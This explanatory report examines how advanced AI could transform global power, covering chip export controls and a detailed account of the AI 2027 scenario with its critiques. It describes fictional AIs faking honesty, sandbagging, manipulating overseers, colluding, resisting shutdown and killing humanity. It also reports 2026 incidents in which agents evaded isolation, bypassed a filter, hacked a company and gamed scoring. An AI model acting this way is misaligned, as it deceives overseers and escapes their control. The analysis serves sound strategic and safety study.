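# How advanced AI could transform the strategic situation: eight scenarios worked through

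## What strategic transformation means, and who the actors are

Strategic transformation is a lasting change in who can compel, deter or outproduce whom. Industrialisation caused one in the nineteenth century, when Britain, and later Germany and the United States, began to make more steel, ships and guns than much larger agrarian empires could. Many researchers and officials think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause another, among states, among firms, and perhaps between people and AI systems.

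Since 2024, forecasters, think tanks and governments have written detailed accounts of how that might happen. In some, companies race in secret to automate AI research, a government takes charge of the leading companies, or rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In others, a small group seizes a state, one economy outgrows the rest of the world, the technology spreads slowly over decades, or people lose influence without anyone taking it from them. In a hopeful one, the United States and China agree to slow down.

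### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a skilled professional. A system that could do a tax lawyer's job one week and a chip designer's the next would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. "A wide variety" is a lower bar than "nearly all", so people using different definitions can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

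Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Such a system would, for instance, outdo the best mathematicians at proofs and the best generals at planning. The Trump administration has lately also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what most people call AI. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains this usage, in which a US rule on "SI chips" is a rule on AI chips.

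An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next. The following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so the whole series fits within two years. This result depends on the speed doubling each time. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the speed of research, each generation takes longer than the last.

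A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals even if they combine. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate to the Soviet Union, so a monopoly on one powerful weapon may not be enough. An AI-directed attack that disabled every rival's nuclear forces at once would be enough. A six-month lead matters little when progress is slow, but late in the series above it would put the leader several generations of AI ahead.

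### Five ways AI could move power

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed five hard problems that AGI would pose for national security. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

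The first problem is the "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and benefits whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means. This works only if the attacker can find weaknesses faster than the defender can repair them. Such an attack would still fall short of a decisive strategic advantage as Mitre describes it, because a state that has lost its cyber forces may still have its missiles.

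The second problem is a systemic shift in the instruments of national power. Mitre draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation found that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI could change the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or central and dispersed command. If AI made submarines easy to track, for example, the states that keep their nuclear deterrent at sea would lose most. The first two problems have opposite implications for how much speed matters. A few months' lead could be decisive if wonder weapons exist, but it matters much less if armies need years to learn to use AI well.

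The third problem is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to non-experts, explaining each step towards making a virulent piece of malware or a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, but he thinks AI agents that can carry out tasks themselves will make building one easier too. In this case power would move from states to small groups.

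"Artificial entities" are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. The worry is that an artificial entity could be misaligned and pursue other aims, and in the extreme case resist being switched off. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, had already suggested that AI could become a geopolitical actor with objectives unlike those of any government or company.

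The last problem is instability, which can arise without AGI. Leaders who believe a rival is close to a decisive lead may strike first or rush to arm, and they may be wrong about how close the rival is.

In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. Secrecy is a plausible example, because a government that keeps its best models secret keeps them from would-be terrorists but also leaves its rivals unsure of its capabilities. Because the list is about threats to national security, it has no separate category for a faction that uses AI to take over its own country, or for a public that slowly stops mattering to its rulers.

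### The actors in December 2026

Frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the best capability of the day, are concentrated in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and the leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Chinese companies release many of their best systems as open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall the model once they are released.

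All of these companies depend on compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and SMIC makes them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has a policy to defend, so his estimate deserves some caution.

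Nvidia shows how much can depend on one firm. It became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that the company's co-founder left on 12 November 2026 and finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily. His departure followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China.

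The Megaspeed affair suggests that the US government, at least, does not act as a single player, although scenario writers often treat governments that way. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting late against the firm, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The US and China also bargain while they compete. Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision.

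The middle powers matter mostly for what they make or host. The Netherlands and Japan supply chip-making machines, and bills before the US Senate would force such allies to match American restrictions. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates host data centres. Israel designs chips, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that new US rules will disrupt Israeli designers who do not already have American approval.

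### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the equipment for making them, in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, further tightened the limits on China's own chip production. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) sets out the measures. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS issued guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), in effect forbids anyone in the world to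 use certain Huawei Ascend chips.

These measures stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them abroad. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity served Chinese firms.

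BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same goes for companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how far the control reaches:

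- Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot split a large customer among several small sites.
- The control follows the chips after the sale. A data centre that later starts renting installed chips to Chinese firms above the limit needs permission.
- Centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

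The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. VOA equates this with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a figure of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The first figure implies about 36,000 units per chip and the second 16,000, so VOA's count evidently refers to a newer and faster chip. Both counts are far below the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train frontier models.

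It is less clear whether the controls will hold, because they depend on data centres knowing who owns their customers and on officials checking. BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights, even though anyone who copies the weights has the model.

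An older objection is that AI has no choke point. Pavel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that computing power was widely available and that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control. The supply chain is evidence against this, at least for the most advanced chips. But denying China those chips also gives it a reason to build its own. The best chip it may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and The Straits Times quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" as Chinese firms try to develop their own chips.

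### Forecasts, recommendations and planning exercises

Accounts of the future that look alike can have different purposes. A forecast describes what its authors think is likely, or at least as likely as any other path they could describe in the same detail. *AI 2027* (2025), the story of a race to automate AI research, is a forecast. A recommendation describes what its authors want to happen. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, recommends a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. A good recommendation can be improbable, so it should be judged by whether the plan would work if leaders tried it.

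A planning exercise tests whether people would be ready for a scenario, regardless of how likely it is. Pavel and colleagues wrote four short scenarios that differ in who controls AI (American companies, the US government, China after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium) and gave them to experts to criticise. RAND has also run "Day After" exercises, including one about a robot insurgency that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential*. Calling such an insurgency unlikely would be a serious objection to a forecast, but not to a planning exercise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop of the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years.

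### Detail and probability

Every detail that an author adds to a forecast makes the whole less probable, or at best leaves it unchanged, because the story comes true only if all of its parts do. Take a scenario with five steps, and suppose that each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the full sequence is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. A sixth step at the same odds brings it down to 12%. The intuition that a richly described story is more likely than a bare one is a mistake common enough for psychologists to have named it the conjunction fallacy.

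The 17% is the probability of that one path, though, and the outcome can be more likely because other paths may also lead to it. Suppose that if the sequence breaks at any step, the world still has a 30% chance of reaching the same outcome another way. The probability of the outcome is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.30, or about 42%. Showing that one step of a scenario is doubtful therefore isn't enough to show that its outcome is doubtful.

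But readers can check detailed claims. A claim as vague as "AI will affect the balance of power" can hardly turn out false, whereas if a dated claim about export controls does, readers can see which part of the author's reasoning went wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is an early example. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and predicted what would happen in AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but lists exceptions. He expected the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not happen.

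The praise carries less weight because it comes from a post announcing *AI 2027*, which the blog's author wrote with Kokotajlo and others. A more systematic attempt, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, scored each prediction for correctness and difficulty, with difficulty ranging from things already generally known to things that no trend pointed to. It rated the predictions "generally very impressive" while noting a decrease in accuracy, but the evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the essay "frighteningly accurate".

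This reputation is partly a selection effect, because few people revisit the 2021 forecasts that failed. The essay also stops in 2026, before any intelligence explosion. Its record is decent evidence that a careful observer can project AI trends a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence about what governments would do with a decisive lead.

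## A secret race to automate AI research

In the first scenario, an American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its small lead over rivals becomes enormous. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows the company from mid-2025 and has two endings. In one, AI systems take over the world and kill almost everyone. In the other, people stay in charge, but only a committee of ten to twenty American executives and officials holds real power.

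OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional companies. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview about the AI race with China.

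### Coding agents, spies and an automated laboratory

In mid-2025 the story's AI agents can order a burrito or look something up in a spreadsheet, but they often bungle the job. Coding agents are more useful, and OpenBrain concentrates on them because better coding speeds up AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone.

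In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary responds by ordering the country's AI companies to pool their research under DeepCent's lead and creating a guarded data-centre zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence services believe they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

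By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain doesn't release the model. Only an inner circle at the company, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do.

In February China steals the weights. The thieves use an insider's access to send the file out in small pieces from many servers, in less than two hours. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Someone in the government suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of it.

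OpenBrain then makes two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of written text. A word of text carries about 17 bits of information, and the new format can carry more than a thousand times as much, but people can no longer read the model's reasoning. The other is a training loop in which a model uses a lot of computing time to solve a problem, and a new model then learns to reach the same answer quickly. OpenBrain uses both to build Agent-3, which codes better than any person. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3.

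By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have little to add. They wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. In July the company announces that it has reached AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3, but keeps the full model for itself. The White House does not grasp until August that an intelligence explosion is under way. It draws up plans to hand rival American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to attack China's. Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty produce no agreement.

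### The research multiplier

The research multiplier is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. *AI 2027* gives the multipliers below for OpenBrain, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Research multiplier | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
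| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 1 week |

Research speeds up far less than one would expect from the size of the AI workforce. In March 2027 the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but research goes only four times as fast. This is because researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and then wait for computers to run them, and more coders don't help much with either.

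Now suppose OpenBrain is running at 50 times the normal speed and DeepCent is two months behind. DeepCent needs two months to get to where OpenBrain is today. In that time OpenBrain does

2 months × 50 = 100 months

of work at the old pace, which is more than eight years' worth. Before AI sped up research, a two-month lead was worth two months. This is how power moves in the story. The gap between the two companies on the calendar hardly changes, but what the gap contains grows until it could decide a war.

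The calculation assumes that OpenBrain keeps up the 50-fold speed for the whole two months, and that there are eight years of improvements left to find. The paper acknowledges that improvements may run out sooner. If the cost of training a model of a given ability normally halves every year, a company at 100 times normal speed halves it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten more halvings are possible. At 50 times normal speed, OpenBrain would use those up in 36 to 73 days. It could reach the limit at about the time DeepCent reached the point where OpenBrain started, and from then on DeepCent would be catching up.

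The 100 months also count only algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and OpenBrain's supply of chips grows no faster than before. Averaging the 50-fold speed for algorithms with the normal speed for compute gives (50 + 1) / 2, or about 25 times normal overall, so the two-month lead is worth about 51 months of overall progress, which is still more than four years. Finally, the calculation assumes that DeepCent can't steal the results, as it stole Agent-2.

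### A misaligned model and a vote

Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer, so it learned to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules the way a chief executive might treat annoying regulations.

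Agent-4 has no reason to escape, so it doesn't try. OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity, and has asked it to design its own successor. Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence against Agent-4 but no proof. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do those tasks badly. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest that its reasoning concerns deception and takeover more than its work requires. But the tools give false alarms, and each clue has an innocent explanation. The team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and use Agent-3 to build something more transparent.

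In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Foreign leaders demand a pause, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee now has formal power over the most capable AI in the world, while Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work. It has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind, so America could lose its lead if the committee stops. The story splits into two versions at the vote, which is 6–4 in both.

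### The race ending

In this version the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, which hide the warning signs, and in November Agent-4 produces Agent-5. The new model is better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure the committee sees whatever will reassure its members. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own scientists' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop when they are winning, and the President agrees.

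By the end of 2027, senior officials and members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours a day. They still make the decisions but rarely go against its advice. "AI 2027" describes December as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

In 2028 DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it against the humans. Each AI then tells its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set aside special economic zones for robot factories and waive the usual regulations, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace both AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs that designed it, although the public believes it serves everyone.

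People then live in comfort for a while, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, although their leaders only pretend to be in charge. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. In this version, people peacefully hand over nearly all the control years before anyone dies. Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 but rejects it because people could probably still switch it off. Robots matter to the plot because an AI that depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories would destroy itself by killing those people.

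### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies' lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. With several dozen outside experts, it builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

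The delay wipes out OpenBrain's lead. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. An enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, now holds power.

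Some committee members daydream about secretly ordering the AIs to obey them. They hold back partly because they don't trust their allies and partly because the AIs' readable reasoning would make such an order hard to hide. The committee also lets its members read each other's conversations with the models.

By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. The President decides to race for outright victory over China, and in April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that really is aligned. In July China's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs write a treaty that Chinese leaders think has won them an honourable peace. It requires both countries to replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding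 AI.

Around 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years, followed by elections. Most countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but directed from Washington. Most people are much richer. The committee has a decisive strategic advantage over every other state. Congress never controls the AIs and has less influence than it had in 2027.

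### What the story needs

- **A research loop that compounds.** Each model has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. If it doesn't, the multiplier stalls at 3 or 4, and OpenBrain has an excellent product but no hold over China.
- **Secrecy.** Congress and the public hear about Agent-4 only through a leak, after the company already depends on it. If OpenBrain released each new model at once, its competitors could use the model in their own research and would soon catch up.
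- **A narrow lead.** A company two years ahead could stop for six months to check its model. With a rival two months behind, any pause looks like surrender.
- **Late government involvement.** The White House takes no firm control until October 2027, when Agent-4 already exists and the government's choices are a gamble, a military strike or a hurried treaty.

Secrecy partly causes the late involvement, so these conditions are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. The race ending also requires the AIs' reasoning to be unreadable. According to the scenario, if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

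In Steven Veld's variant of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), posted on the team's blog, two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain and Agent-4 resists shutdown. A lead this small is closer to the actual state of the American industry, and it makes stopping harder, because a company that pauses falls behind its American competitors before it falls behind China.

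### Objections to the dates

The scenario's dates rest partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. When the scenario was written, this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. The scenario's model estimated when the time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's best coders.

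Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can do) must be to automate AI research, or whether the doublings will speed up. Even a small speed-up can move the forecast by well over a year. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks today and its horizon doubles every four months. It reaches a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 27 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months.

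In July 2025 the authors revised the model, which pushed its median date back by a year and a half. In December they replaced a graph of time horizons because they had drawn the original curve wrongly. By August 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, was saying that the method had "huge weaknesses", and it has since added other methods.

They also reply that readers took the title too literally. When they published, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put full automation of coding at 2030, although the model's estimate was December 2028. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

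The strategic argument depends more on how quickly AI progress accelerates than on the date when it does. A two-month lead at 50 times normal speed is worth as much in 2031 as in 2027. But if AI took ten years to go from automated coding to superintelligence, rivals would have time to copy the leader and governments would have time to respond.

### Objections about bottlenecks

Even perfect coding can't speed up the parts of research that aren't coding. If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast coders can make it at most four times faster. To go much faster than that, a company needs more computers or better judgement about which experiments to run.

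The paper accepts this, and says its multipliers already allow for it. A footnote explains that getting beyond a multiplier of about 25 would take AI that is far better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. So the disagreement is about how far good judgement can replace computing power. A multiplier of 50 is conceivable if a brilliant researcher can learn from one experiment what an ordinary one learns from ten, but probably not if most experiments need the same computing time whoever designs them.

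The authors have since moved slightly towards their critics. In August 2026 they changed their forecasting model to account for a company having to train a new AI model before it benefits from most software improvements, which made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting work, also gives a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the step from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months. However, the forecasting model leaves out AI possibly speeding up chip design and manufacturing, so Halstead and Lifland shorten the longer paths to adjust for that.

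Other critics doubt that the outside world could change so fast. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner that people were starting to see the "enormous inertia in the real world". Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said that a superintelligent military computer would not automatically fit into the strategic documents that officials have built up over twenty years.

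These objections matter little before October 2027, because nearly everything important until then happens inside one company, but they matter much more afterwards. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys a tenth of America's car factories to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and total production of all kinds of robots approaches a million a month by mid-2028. AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody has ever converted factories so quickly, but argues that it is plausible because superintelligent AI would be directing every supplier and every worker on the floor at once. That argument assumes the intelligence explosion has already happened, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the earlier chapters.

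### Is the slowdown ending too hopeful?

The slowdown ending depends on a lot going right in about six months. The isolated copies of Agent-4 have to be bad at coordinating their lies. Researchers have to find a training method that works, under pressure from a rival that hasn't stopped. They then have to trust Safer-4 based on tests that AIs mostly wrote, with only one chance to get it right. The ambitious people on the committee have to restrain each other, and a hostile Chinese superintelligence has to accept the smaller share of a bargain and keep to it.

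The authors don't claim that this is likely. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then looked for the most likely way people could keep control from the same starting point. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they don't endorse many of the choices people make in either ending. Their own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is quite different.

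That answers the charge of wishful thinking, but the second ending also gives a small, mostly unelected group power over every country, with only its members' suspicion of one another to stop the group from abusing it. Readers can easily take this ending as the good outcome, since it is good for most people in the story.

### The predictions so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first nine months of the group's story with actual events. It found that the quantities it could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of the story would take about 18 months in reality. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as agents that impress people and then fail in practice, were on schedule.

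Results varied widely around the average. By mid-2025, the best coding model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, compared with 85% in the story. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the story's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as the story had predicted. The average pace rises to 75% if every prediction counts equally, but nearly half of the predictions were about compute, so the authors preferred to average by category.

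*AI 2027* scored lowest on the speed-up of AI research, which its whole plot depends on. A METR experiment published after the scenario found that early coding tools helped less than people had assumed, so the authors lowered their estimate of the starting point. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog calls the resulting grade arguably too harsh, because AI's contribution did grow during 2025. Later evidence will have to settle whether AI research is now speeding itself up, but the authors' own estimate put the speed-up behind the scenario's.

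By August 2026 the overall figure was between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures, and Kokotajlo was using 75%. The authors graded themselves, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their calculations and listed their mistakes. The biggest measurable miss was on public opinion, where far fewer people than predicted named AI as the country's most important problem.

"China Wakes Up", the chapter set in mid-2026, also looks wrong. The authors saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies. In the story, that merger is how DeepCent stays close enough to frighten Washington with only a tenth of the world's compute. DeepCent's real counterparts were still about seven months behind the American leaders, close to the six in the story. The race among American companies was closer than in the story, with a lead of zero to two months rather than three to nine. Congress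 has also had more warning than in the story. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

### The authors' changing forecasts

At the end of 2025 the team released a new forecasting model with later dates. The Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034, and headlined the story as a delay to the end of humanity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. Part of the confusion probably came from the model's website, which first used Lifland's more cautious settings by default and later switched to Kokotajlo's.

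The forecasts then moved earlier again. They concern the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. In August, both forecasts moved slightly earlier still.

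Kokotajlo's August reasoning is simple enough to follow by hand. He estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings:

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure, however. If AI now makes coding only 20% faster, the same sum takes 33 months and gives May 2029.

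Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. From August, the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or voluntary pause that slowed development would make the forecast dates too early without showing that the model was wrong.

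### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

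Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

Events have partly resembled *AI 2027*. Many copies of a model worked together in ways their developers had not intended, but the companies' security was worse than in the story. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 OpenBrain would be able to protect itself against top criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. In August the AI Futures Project judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against AI agents, so it doubted that either had reached that level of security.

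METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored. That is closer to Agent-3, which cheats to get good marks, than to Agent-4, which has long-term aims and hides them. Agent-4 also never breaks out, because it gains more power by behaving well than it would by escaping. So the incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but they provide little evidence about whether any model is patiently deceiving its developer.

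The companies were also more open than OpenBrain, which kept its safety team's memo secret until someone leaked it. They published accounts of what had happened, and OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A company whose research was moving at 50 times normal speed would find it much harder to pause, because in two weeks it would lose progress that would normally take almost two years.

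## A government takes charge of the leading AI companies

In *AI 2027*, the White House takes firm control of OpenBrain only after a misaligned model has begun to run much of the company. In the next scenario, the American government moves earlier and draws the leading AI companies into a national project. It gets months ahead of China, uses that lead to gain military superiority and then offers its rivals terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, described this path in his book-length essay "Situational Awareness". He also runs an investment fund that bets on AI, so he gains if others come to share his expectations.

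### From start-ups to a national project

Aschenbrenner offers the national project mainly as a prediction. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the state, he expects it by 2027 or 2028 in roughly these steps:

1. AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work, and leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close.
2. Something frightens Washington. An AI helps a novice towards a biological weapon, say, or hacks critical systems by itself, or investigators find Chinese spies throughout the AI companies.
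3. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. The companies more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.
5. The project builds superintelligence and uses it first to defend the country against new weapons, then to replace most of the American arsenal.
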